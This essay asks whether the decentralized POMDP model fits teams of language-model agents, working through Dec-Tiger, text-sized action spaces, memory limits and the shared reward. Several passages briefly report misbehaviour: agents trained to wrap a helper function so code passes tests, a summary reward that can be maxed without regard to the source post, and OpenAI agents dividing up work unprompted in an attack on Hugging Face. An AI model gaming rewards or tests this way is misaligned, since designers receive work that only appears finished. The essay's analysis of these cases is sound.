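# Does the Dec-POMDP model fit teams of language-model agents?

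## The Dec-POMDP and teams of language-model agents

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of several agents that work toward one goal while each sees only part of the situation. Bernstein and colleagues proposed it in 2000, according to Seuken and Zilberstein's *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (2005). Researchers at the time had in mind rovers exploring a planet, helicopters flying together, sensor networks, and two senders sharing one message channel. In these problems, each agent has a short list of actions, and a number measures how well the team has done. More recently, researchers have applied the model to teams of language models, which read and write text, so neither their observations nor their actions form a short list.

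The name "Dec-POMDP" reflects three models, each of which builds on the one before. In a Markov decision process, a single agent sees the state of the world at each step and then acts. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets noisy or incomplete observations instead of the state itself. The decentralized version (Dec-POMDP) has multiple agents, each with its own observations.

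### The parts of the model

As Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, define it, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S, with a probability for each state at the start;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i. At every step each agent takes one action, and the n actions together form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
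- a transition function, which gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a set of observations Oᵢ for each agent, and an observation function, which gives the probability Pr(o | a, s′) of each joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) once a has led to s′. Agent i receives oᵢ and nothing else;
- a reward function R(s, a), which returns one number for the whole team;
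- a horizon H, the number of steps.

The definition of a Dec-POMDP does not give agents access to each other's actions, and they see the reward only if the modeler includes it in an observation. Messages are ordinary actions and observations. For example, marking a blackboard is an action, and seeing the mark is an observation. All the agents share one reward. If each agent had its own, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, in which "the best joint policy" has no clear meaning because what is best for one agent may be bad for another.

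Each agent chooses its actions using only its local history hᵢ, the alternating sequence of its observations and actions from its first observation to its latest. A policy πᵢ assigns an action, or a probability for every action, to each possible local history. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent, and its value is the team's expected total reward over the H steps. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value.

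The decentralized part of the model sits in one equation. Given the local histories h₁, …, hₙ, the probability of a joint action is a product, which Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, write out for language models:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Each factor depends only on one agent's history, so changing what agent 2 has seen does not change agent 1's probabilities. Two agents that must both call heads or both call tails therefore cannot guarantee a match by each tossing a coin, since the tosses match only half the time. They need a rule agreed beforehand, such as always calling heads, or a signal that both can see. A Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon always has at least one optimal joint policy that uses no randomness.

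A single agent in a POMDP can summarize its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and update that belief after every observation. Oliehoek and Amato explain that agents in a team can't do this, because the update requires the joint action and the joint observation, and no agent has either. In general, each agent must therefore keep its whole history. A belief about the state would not be enough even if an agent could compute it, because the agent also has to predict what the others will do.

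### Two agents and a tiger

The usual small example is the decentralized tiger problem, Dec-Tiger, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. Behind one is a treasure and behind the other a tiger, and each arrangement has probability one half. At every step each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. When either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure land behind the doors at random again and both agents hear pure noise. Neither can tell that this has happened. Oliehoek and Amato give these rewards:

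| What the two agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents have listened once and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. The tiger is there with probability 0.85, so the right-hand door is probably safe. The expected reward for opening it depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 will open the right-hand door no matter what, the expected reward is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. If agent 2 will listen again, the expected reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5.

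But suppose agent 2 acts on what it heard, as agent 1 is about to do. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) gives a probability of 0.7225 that both hear correctly, 0.0225 that both hear wrongly, and 0.1275 for each of the two cases in which only one hears correctly. So agent 2 also heard the tiger on the left with probability 0.745. With probability 0.255 it heard the tiger on the right, so it opens the left-hand door and the team loses 100. The expected reward is now 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2.

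Agent 1 has the same evidence about the tiger in all of these cases, but the answer ranges from 9.5 to −12.2 because the partner differs. An agent that reasons only about the tiger will open the door. To choose well, it also needs probabilities for what its partner has heard and needs to know what the partner would do in response.

With two steps to play, the pair does best by listening twice, for a total of −4. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) gives 5.19 as the best value with three steps. The pair reaches this value if each agent listens twice, then opens the door away from the tiger if its own two hearings agree and listens again if they don't. Under this plan, the two agents still open different doors about 3 percent of the time. If they could tell each other what they had heard without losing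 points or using a step, they would earn 10.8 on average in two steps, almost 15 points more than without communication. They would listen once, compare what they heard, open a door together if both heard the tiger on the same side, and otherwise listen again.

### A team that writes software

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. The prompt is the text the model is given at the start, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Some responses contain a tool call, a line in a set format that makes the software take an action such as running a test or opening a file. The software then adds the result to the next prompt. A language-model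 agent is a model run in a loop of these prompts and responses. A team is several agents working on one job, each with its own prompt, while a program combines their responses or passes them between agents.

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small software team made up of two instances of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small language model for programming. The two agents write one Python program without communicating. One agent, the helper, writes an auxiliary function, and the other writes the main function, which should use the auxiliary one. A script joins the two functions and scores the result. Both functions must be present and the syntax must be valid. The score rises with the number of tests passed, and there is a bonus if the main function properly calls the auxiliary one.

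One of the tasks is to write prime_fib(n), which returns the n-th number that is both a Fibonacci number and a prime. In a natural split, the helper could check whether a number is prime while the main writer runs through the Fibonacci numbers. The main writer then has to call a function it has not seen. Its position is much like that of the agent in the hallway, because what it should write depends on what its partner has written. Liu and colleagues treat each prompt as an observation and each complete response as an action, and call this version of the model the LLM Dec-POMDP.

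Teams in practical use are larger and messier. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running several coding agents at once that could not see one another's work. Groth copied and pasted bug reports between them and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. Since late summer 2026, an orchestrator agent has taken over much of this work. It starts a separate agent for each piece of work and coordinates them, but builds nothing itself.

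### Learning in place of planning

The tiger agents get their policies from a planner that is given every probability in the problem. Nobody has those probabilities for a software project. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them, because the training algorithm uses the rewards an agent receives to shift its policy toward actions that earned more. In a language-model agent, the policy is the network itself. Training draws several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights to make the better ones more probable. Liu and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment keeps changing, so agents that each learn on their own are not guaranteed to converge.

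Centralized training with decentralized execution is the common way around this. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) lists it among the dominant frameworks for learning in Dec-POMDPs. During training, the algorithm may use pooled information, including every agent's history. Often it trains a critic, a second network that estimates the team's future reward from the joint history, and makes a response more probable when the outcome is better than that estimate. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own history. In the coding pair, the training program uses both functions and the test results, but after training the main writer receives only its own prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that standard critics scale poorly to action and observation spaces as large as those of text, though Chen and colleagues do train one.

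Planning methods worked this way before learning methods did. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), by Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, a single computation uses the full model to produce all the policies, which the agents then carry out separately. During execution, each agent knows its own history and the joint policy. An agent in the tiger problem therefore knows how its partner would respond to anything it might hear, but not what the partner has actually heard. Two language models from different companies, working together for the first time, have no such knowledge of each other.

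### Three senses of fit

Whether the model fits such a team is really more than one question, and the answers can differ.

Representational fit means that someone can write the situation down in the model's terms. The coding pair meets this test easily. It has two agents, and the state holds the task, the code so far and whatever the user really wants. Prompts are observations, responses are actions, the score is the reward, and a cap on the number of turns is the horizon. The test is easy to meet because a hidden state can hold nearly anything. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, part of the state belongs to the user, and neither the agents nor the reward function has access to it. A problem with no given reward can also be written as a Dec-POMDP. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) does this by positing a latent reward, and the agents learn from preferences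 between whole runs of the team.

Computational fit means that methods built for Dec-POMDPs can run on the situation once it has been written as one. The same team can fit one family of methods and not another. Dec-Tiger has only three actions per agent, yet it has 729 deterministic joint policies over two steps and about 10⁶⁰ over six, which is too many to try them all. A coding agent that may write 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions at a single step, more than any planner could list. Reinforcement learning can still be used because it works from a sample of responses, and Liu and colleagues trained their pair this way.

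Predictive fit is the most demanding kind. It requires that what the Dec-POMDP implies about what the agents will do or can achieve matches what they actually do. In the prime_fib example, the helper could write a function that takes one number and returns yes or no, or a function that returns a list of all primes up to some limit. Either works if the main writer assumes the same, but a mismatch breaks the program. The two matching pairs can have equal value in the Dec-POMDP, in which case nothing in the equations favors either. Yet two language models that learned from much the same public code may well both lean toward the yes-or-no version. So even when the Dec-POMDP describes the situation and the training algorithm runs, the Dec-POMDP doesn't predict which program these two agents will write at their first attempt.

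*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which also starts from the Dec-POMDP, gives a small example of this leaning. In one of its games, a light switched on could stand for a cat and a light left off for a dog, or the reverse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then wrote that "on" usually goes with the first option, and weighed a safe move worth 5 against a possible 10. One transcript is weak evidence, but the guess came from habits of written language, which no component of the standard Dec-POMDP definition describes.

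The model can also support correct conclusions about quantities that nobody can compute. For example, letting the two coding agents read each other's drafts cannot lower their best possible score, even though that score can't be computed, because the best joint policy could ignore the drafts. This applies only to the best joint policy, and two particular language models may still do worse with more to read.

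Agents may behave as the model implies even when the model leaves out what its author wanted. Liu and colleagues found that tasks that do not divide well could push training toward main functions that merely wrap the helper function. Such a program can pass the tests and perhaps also earn the bonus for calling the helper. If so, the agents did what reward maximizers should do. The fault would be one of representation, because the reward the researchers wrote left out part of what they wanted.

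### Who uses the model, and who doubts it

Amato, who co-wrote the textbook, belongs to the Northeastern University group that wrote both Liu and colleagues' paper and Chen and colleagues' paper. The group argues for the model partly on practical grounds. With one joint reward, agents can specialize as the task requires without anyone designing a separate reward for each role. Agents that act on their own histories can run in parallel, and each needs less text in its context. Many learning algorithms also already exist for the model.

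In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems called multi-agent lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environment that are central to multi-agent theory. An orchestrator or a fixed workflow makes the models cooperate, they say, and some of these systems are just ensembles that take a vote over independent answers. They criticize the field as a whole and don't single out the Dec-POMDP. Still, if they are right about a given team, we can model it as a Dec-POMDP but will learn rather little from doing so.

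Liu and colleagues observe that most language models learn separately, with no particular attention to coordination, and La Malfa and colleagues make nearly the same complaint. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Both Chen and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues cite MARFT, a 2025 paper by Liao and colleagues on fine-tuning teams of language models by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cite it as a general formulation of the problem. La Malfa and colleagues consider such work promising for giving models specialized roles, but they doubt that fine-tuning alone can make a model able to cooperate or compete, and they want cooperation to be part of pre-training.

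Understanding AI reports in *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. That weakens the complaint about isolated training, at least for OpenAI's newer models. In an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that became public in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted to, which is hard to describe as an ensemble vote.

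## Text as action and observation

Teams of language-model agents do all their joint work by reading and writing text. In the tiger problem, each agent has three actions and hears the tiger on one of two sides. A Dec-POMDP for language models needs a replacement for these short lists of actions and observations.

### The LLM Dec-POMDP in full

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, define the LLM Dec-POMDP as a list of ten items, ⟨I, V, C, M, S, {Oᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, R, T, H⟩. The set of agents I, the transition function T and the horizon H, which here counts turns, are the same as in any Dec-POMDP. The other seven are:

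- V is the vocabulary, the set of all tokens that can appear in a prompt or a response;
- C is the size of each agent's context window, in tokens;
- M is the largest number of tokens in one response;
- S is the set of states. Each state has two parts, s = (s_sys, s_usr), one for the system and one for the user;
- Oᵢ is the set of observations of agent i. An observation is a prompt, which gives a partial and noisy view of the state;
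- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i. An action is a complete response;
- R(s_sys, a) is the team's reward, which depends on the system part of the state and on the joint response a.

Only V, C and M are new. The state is split into a system part, which the reward program can read, and a user part, which it can't. The agents see neither part directly. In the prime_fib task, the system part contains the task description, the code and the test results. The user part contains whatever the user has in mind, such as whether counting starts at zero or one if the request leaves that open. The user's next message may give the agents some evidence about the user part, but that part has no direct effect on the reward.

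The list leaves out the probabilities of the starting states and the observation function, which are both part of the textbook definition. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* includes both. The observation function is worth specifying because, for a language-model agent, it is largely a program that somebody wrote, which copies only part of the state into each agent's prompt. For a rover, the observation function describes a camera that the engineers have to take as it is, but changing two lines of the prompt program could show the main writer the helper's function, and the team would then face a different Dec-POMDP.

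With |V| tokens in the vocabulary, each agent has |V|^M possible responses and |V|^C possible prompts. The response count assumes every response has exactly M tokens. Chen and colleagues allow any length up to M, which is more realistic but barely changes the count. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all the shorter responses together add about 0.001 percent to the total.

### What finiteness proves

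The case for applying a model built for short lists to agents that write text rests on these sets being finite. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The vocabulary contains a finite number of tokens.
2. No response has more than M tokens, and no prompt has more than C.
3. So each agent has a finite number of actions and a finite number of observations.
4. The numbers of agents and turns are finite too, so there are finitely many joint histories.
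5. Given the joint history and the latest joint response, the next prompts and the reward follow with fixed probabilities.
6. So the team's problem is a finite Dec-POMDP.

The state can be finite even though a user's intentions are not a string of tokens. Under step 5, the joint history fixes the probabilities of every observation and reward the agents will receive, so it can itself serve as the state, and step 4 makes it finite. Very little violates step 5, since users changing their minds and websites going down can be modeled as random events. The step fails only when the probabilities drift from one episode to the next, for example because a user has learned from earlier sessions how to phrase requests.

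The argument is sound. Because the problem is finite, the coding pair has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. For every pair of prompts, there is a best pair of functions to write.

But the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to language. Every step would still hold if both models were replaced with programs that pick each token at random. The argument therefore shows that a Dec-POMDP can represent a team of language-model agents, but it can't support any conclusion about how language models coordinate.

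It doesn't improve computational fit either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, each agent has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible actions, and a pair has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ joint actions, compared with nine in the tiger problem. A deterministic policy for a single turn assigns one response to every possible prompt. If prompts also have 1,000 tokens, the number of such policies is 10 raised to the power 5,000 × 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. No planner can enumerate the actions, and no learner can keep a separate estimate for each. Guarantees that require a learner to try every action many times still hold, but they are useless for this problem. One training method in the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues compares four joint responses per history on the writing and coding tasks.

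What rescues part of the computational fit is the way a language model produces a response. If the response consists of tokens w₁, …, w_m and h is the local history, then

π(w₁…w_m | h) = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × p(w_m | h, w₁, …, w_m₋₁)

Each factor comes from a distribution over 100,000 tokens, which the network computes easily. The software can therefore draw one of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses without listing them all. It can also compute the probability of any given response in a single pass through the network, by adding the logarithms of the factors. These two operations are enough for a method that draws responses and compares their rewards, but they don't help a method find the highest-valued action. Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) add in *MARFT* that policies derived from value estimates can favor text that scores well but that people can't understand.

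### One token at a time, or a whole response

The factorization also suggests a different model, in which each token is an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes both options for a single agent. At the token level, the state is the request plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. At the response level, the action is everything the agent writes in one turn, so a one-turn task is a single decision.

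Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, present the choice as a trade: the token-level model has fewer actions per step and a much longer horizon. For an episode of four turns, with the vocabulary and the response length used above, the trade looks like this:

| | Each response is an action | Each token is an action |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 100,000 |
| Steps in the episode | 4 | up to 4,000 |
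| Where reward can arrive | after any response | only after the last token of a response |

Liao and colleagues express the gain as a drop in complexity from |V|^L to |V| × L, where L is the length of the response. With 100,000 options at each of 1,000 steps, that is a drop from 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁸. The second number is the sum of the options at every step of one response. The agent can still write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses, but the token-level model arranges them as paths through a tree instead of as items on a list.

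When each token is an action, rewards are sparse (last row of the table). An unfinished function can't be tested, so every token but the last earns zero, and the training algorithm has to work out which earlier tokens deserve credit. Liao and colleagues call the reward extremely sparse and say that the value estimates therefore need careful training. Liu and colleagues treated whole responses as actions, partly because rewards for single tokens are often uninformative, but they call the best choice of action unit an open question.

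*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single agent, every complete episode has the same probability and total reward whether each token or each whole turn counts as an action. This holds if the rewards and stopping rules match and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Many reinforcement-learning methods break the last condition by multiplying the reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99, each token is a step, and the reward is the fraction of tests passed, which arrives at the last token. At the start of writing, a 100-token function that passes half the tests is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.18, while a 1,000-token function that passes all of them is worth 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. An agent trained on this objective would learn to write short code even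 when it fails more tests. Liao and colleagues avoid this by using separate discount factors for turns and tokens and setting the token factor to exactly 1.

Even with matching objectives, the two descriptions can lead to different training. Algorithms typically improve an approximation of the expected reward. Ren and colleagues show that when the approximation works token by token, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by an extra amount that grows with the maximum response length.

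They also have some evidence that the turn is a more natural unit than the token. Across 2,048 runs of a search agent, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5 percent of the within-run variation in a critic's token-by-token estimates. All these runs came from training one agent on one kind of task, though, and a critic's estimates reflect only what it has learned. Code may well be different, since Liu and colleagues (2026) report that in their coding experiments a single wrong token can break a program and make the reward drop abruptly.

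The token-level model is also awkward for a team, because a Dec-POMDP moves all its agents forward together, one joint action per step. If the helper stops after 40 tokens and the main writer needs 900, the model must assign the helper 860 blank actions for the remaining steps. This is mathematically valid, but it describes the helper's behavior poorly.

The 2026 paper describes responses as macro-actions, which are actions made up of many smaller ones. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard version of a Dec-POMDP with macro-actions, where each macro-action has a condition for starting, an internal policy that picks the smaller actions, and a condition for stopping. A response can be made to fit this definition. It starts when a prompt arrives, its internal policy is the model's token probabilities, and it stops at an end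 marker or after M tokens. But then each agent has only one macro-action, "respond", and everything of interest happens inside it. To get the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ actions back, each possible string has to count as its own macro-action, which has little to do with the original idea of a few reusable skills.

### Different strings, same effect

Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings are gibberish. But even if only three tokens were plausible at each point in a 1,000-token response, there would still be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Many of these would be equivalent in practice. For example, a function that tests whether a number is prime might use two local variables. Renaming them changes the string but not what the function does. With 10,000 usable names, the function has almost 100 million versions, even if the comments and spacing stay the same.

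Changing one character can break a program. If the helper's function has an extra letter in its name, the main function's call to it fails, and so do the tests. In the 2026 paper's coding tasks, the auxiliary function is always named aux, which removes that particular risk.

Some one-character changes to a function matter only when certain other code calls it. The usual prime test tries each possible divisor i while i × i ≤ n. If a model writes < in place of ≤, the function wrongly accepts the squares of primes, such as 9 and 25. Yet prime_fib would still return the right answers, because no Fibonacci number is the square of a prime. The two versions of the helper are interchangeable for this task but not for some others. So whether two actions are equivalent depends on what the partner does with them, and nobody could merge the duplicates in advance by looking at one agent's responses. There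 is also no general procedure for deciding whether two programs always behave the same.

A Dec-POMDP can represent all of this. If two responses have the same effect, the transition and reward functions have the same entries for both. But the definition has no notion of similarity between strings. Each action is just a label, and the functions can assign any transitions and rewards to it. A learner that used only the definition would have to discover the effect of each of the 100 million versions separately.

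Language models instead use the same weights for all strings, so training that makes one version of the function more probable will usually make its renamed versions more probable too. This is why a model can learn something about a set of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses from a handful of samples. A small, randomly initialized network would learn almost nothing in the same Dec-POMDP. The computational fit of the LLM Dec-POMDP therefore depends on how a pretrained network generalizes, which is not one of the Dec-POMDP's ten items.

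### A short menu of moves

One solution is to give the agents a short list of actions. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) does this for teams that write documents and code. The agents choose from actions such as "plan", "draft section", "integrate", "lint" (run an automatic check for common errors), "unit-test", "repair" and "finalize". Each action has conditions that must hold before and after it. For example, "draft section" may change only the part of the document assigned to that agent, and "repair" is available only after a failed check or test.

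The trained teams took 8.6 turns on average. Choosing among seven moves nine times gives about 40 million possible sequences. A computer can easily go through that many, so the classical methods look usable again.

The move "draft section" doesn't determine what the section contains, so the writing has to fit into the model in one of two ways. One is to count the text as part of the action, so that an action is "draft section" plus the words. This brings back the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible actions. The other is to count only the move as the action and leave the words to the transition function, which makes the set of actions tiny. But then the helper in the coding pair makes the same move whether it writes a yes-or-no function or one that lists primes. Whether the two functions fit together becomes a matter of chance, because the model no longer includes the choice that the agents needed to coordinate.

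The transition function also depends on the language model, because the probability that a draft is good varies with which model writes it and what is in that model's context window at the time. Replacing the model with a newer one, or training it further, changes the probabilities the planner relies on. Classical macro-actions raise this problem less often, because a robot's routine for driving to a waypoint usually stays the same while the planner decides when to use it.

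Menus can also rule out sensible behavior. Under Qiu and colleagues' rules, an agent that spots a bug by reading the code can't repair it until some check or test has failed, so a bug that no test covers may remain. In a Dec-POMDP, taking actions away never raises the value of the best joint policy, but it may help a particular team that would otherwise waste its turns. Qiu and colleagues restrict actions to get fewer chatter loops and a log that people can read. Their trained teams did use fewer turns than the baselines, but it is unclear how much the menu contributed, because their ablations on the writing tasks remove parts of the training method and the reward but keep the menu.

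A fixed menu of actions loses much less when the environment allows only a few moves. In *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) put language models in simulated homes, where the agents move fruit or prepare a meal using commands such as Grab(object) and GoTo(location). The simulator carries out each command with its own routines, so listing Grab(apple) as an action leaves out no text. The command can fail, for instance if there is no apple in the room, but an ordinary transition function can represent this. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) likewise replaces each agent's basic actions with a library of options, from which a small language model picks. However, the agents in Li, Bai and colleagues' study can also send each other messages in ordinary language, which makes the action set as large as it would be without a menu.

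Choosing from a menu with a language model differs slightly from choosing with a table of values. If the software scores each item by the probability of its text, longer names tend to score lower. For example, when every token has probability one half, a three-token command scores 0.125 and a six-token command about 0.016. Liao and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or words. An ordinary Dec-POMDP needs no such correction because the length of an action's name has no effect in it.

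Some remedies restrict an agent's responses without reducing them to a fixed list. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break a given grammar. The agent can then write only well-formed commands, so it doesn't have to learn the format from the reward alone. The same survey covers methods that learn a small set of abstract actions and use a second model to turn each one into text, though researchers have so far tried these only on models of moderate size. In one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues use, every response is a form with fixed fields: facts to share, requests for information, the intended next step, whether the agent is ready, at most one tool call and perhaps a final answer. Some of these fields hold free text, so the agents can still tell each other things the designers didn't foresee,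 and the set of possible actions is still far too large to list.

### What agents forget

In the theory, a policy may use the whole local history, but language-model agents often can't. If one prompt may fill the context window, as the count |V|^C allows, two prompts may not fit. With a window of 8,000 tokens and responses of up to 1,000, an agent's history at its fourth turn can reach 35,000 tokens, from four prompts and three responses. Chen and colleagues define the history as held in a window of at most C tokens. The software in the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues keeps the most recent C tokens and drops the oldest. The oldest text usually includes the task, so a long enough episode would lose the task first, unless later prompts repeat it. Qiu and colleagues give each agent a short window of recent history, its own notes and a running summary of the team's decisions.

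Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it no longer has information it once had, possibly including its own earlier actions. In the tiger problem, the best three-step plan, worth 5.19, has each agent compare its two hearings. Agents that have kept only the second hearing can't carry out this plan. Their expected total is about −16.2 if each opens the door that its second hearing suggests, and −6 if both listen again instead.

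With imperfect recall, there may also be no deterministic optimal joint policy. Suppose an agent has two turns, in which it must run the tests and then submit the code. By the second turn, the record of the test run has dropped out of its context window, so the window contains exactly the same text on both turns. A deterministic policy produces the same response twice, so the agent either tests twice and never submits, or submits without having tested. A policy that chooses between the two actions by coin toss tests and then submits a quarter of the time.

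Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that Dec-POMDP theory has long included agents with limited memory. In a problem with no last step, histories grow forever, so planners use finite-state controllers. A controller has a fixed set of memory states, a rule that picks an action in each of them, and a rule that picks the next memory state after each observation. The tiger plan needs only six memory states: nothing heard yet, left once, right once, left twice, right twice, and one of each. On this view, a language model with a context window is just a large controller. Its memory states are the possible contents of the window, its action rule is the network, and its update rule is whatever the software does to the window between turns.

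An agent that writes its own notes is a good test of this reply. When its window fills, the agent writes a summary, the software deletes the old text, and the agent carries on from the summary. The same history can lead to different summaries on different runs, but controllers may have random update rules too. The notes can also be modeled as part of the state, with writing them as an action and reading them as an observation. This second version suits notes in a shared file better, because a teammate might edit them. Both versions describe the agent in the Dec-POMDP's terms, so the reply succeeds for representational fit.

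A controller with a window of 8,000 tokens has up to 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ memory states, compared with six for the tiger plan. That is too many to process for planners that improve a controller one memory state at a time.

Predictive fit suffers for a different reason. A planner chooses the update rule by its effect on the team's reward, so an optimal controller keeps what the team will need. A language model told to summarize its work writes what summaries usually contain. Suppose the helper in the coding pair returns a list of primes while the main writer's code treats the result as yes or no. Python counts a non-empty list as yes, so the program accepts far too many numbers. The main writer works out the cause from the test results, fixes its code and notes that it has repaired the loop, but it leaves out the one fact it will need at the next turn, that the helper returns a list. Training can change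 what the agent writes down, because notes are text like any other response. Without such training, results about the best controller of a given size predict little about this agent.

Chen and colleagues come closest to training the memory directly. Besides the text, each agent has a small recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from turn to turn and passes part of it to the language model. They call the network's output a belief, though it isn't the exact set of probabilities that a lone agent in a POMDP can compute. After each practice run, the training program retrieves what the agents couldn't see, including the partner's actions, and trains the network to predict it. This teaches the memory to keep facts about the partner as well as the task. On a simulated phone, where one agent reads the data and the other acts on it, the addition raised the success rate from 59.2 to 77.5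 percent.

They also prove that the team's combined summary loses nothing of value if the expected reward, given that summary, doesn't depend on the rest of the history. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a summary. They acknowledge that compression discards information and that their method helps only when the better estimates make up for the loss. In their experiments the language models also keep their ordinary text history, so only the critic has to rely on the summary alone.

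In a team, what one agent forgets changes what the other should do. If agent 1 in the three-step tiger plan forgets its first hearing and opens a door based only on the second, while agent 2 still follows the plan, the expected total reward falls from 5.19 to about −6.5, slightly worse than if both had only listened. Agent 2 remembers everything and follows the plan correctly, but it relies on a partner whose memory doesn't work as the plan assumes. A planner that designs both controllers fits each agent's policy to the other's memory, but there is no guarantee of this fit when an agent's partner writes its own summaries.

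The agents in Li and colleagues' homes share one list of advice on how to write useful messages. After receiving a message, an agent can revise the list, and all the agents use the new version from then on. Because the list is shared, it fits the Dec-POMDP model better as part of the state than as any one agent's private memory. Sharing it lets each agent know what advice the others have, but not what else has dropped out of their context windows.

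## The common reward

A team of language-model agents usually comes with a paragraph of instructions rather than a table of rewards like the one in the tiger problem. Anyone who models such a team as a Dec-POMDP therefore has to define the reward R(s, a), which could be any of three things.

### What R can stand for

R may be the designer's standard, by which the person who set up the team would judge the finished work. It may be the training signal, the number a training program computes after each run and uses to adjust the agents' weights. Or it may be the agents' aim, the goal that best explains what they do. The tiger problem doesn't require distinguishing these, because the planner maximizes the designer's reward table and the agents carry out the plan.

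*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the designer's standard from the reward signal, using the example of a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice has a task in mind, which may draw on knowledge that Bob lacks, and writes a reward function to get him to do it. The paper adds that, besides defining the task, a reward function often gives small rewards along the way to make the task easier to learn. When a designer adds these rewards, the signal deliberately differs from the standard.

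The common reward can also differ from the designer's goal by more than the designer would like. In one experiment in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, two small models summarize Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. The scoring program gives full marks for length if the detailed summary is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the brief one. It also rewards new words in the detailed summary, some overlap in vocabulary, and transition words. It never compares either summary with the post, so the models could earn a perfect score with summaries unrelated to it.

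Suppose a company starts two copies of an off-the-shelf model, tells them to fix a bug, and then accepts or rejects the result. The company's criteria for accepting a fix are the designer's standard. There is no training signal, because nothing adjusts the weights. The model's developer trained it earlier, but on other tasks and with other scores. The instructions alone don't establish that the two copies have a common aim, because that depends on how they behave.

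### The objection that there is no reward

Teams like this one invite a simple objection:

1. A Dec-POMDP needs one numerical reward that all the agents share.
2. Agents that work from instructions receive no numerical reward.
3. So a Dec-POMDP can't model them.

The first premise is true by definition, but it requires only that the function R exists. The second premise is true of most deployed teams. A test script may print a score into an agent's prompt, but that score is just another observation. The objection's conclusion follows only if agents in a Dec-POMDP also receive the reward while they act.

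Agents in a Dec-POMDP don't see the common reward when they act. Each agent's policy uses only its local history, and in the LLM Dec-POMDP of Liu and colleagues, only the training algorithm uses the rewards. The agents in the tiger problem don't see their score either. Seeing it would make the problem easier, because an agent that listened and saw a score of −101 would know that its partner had opened a door and that the tiger might have moved.

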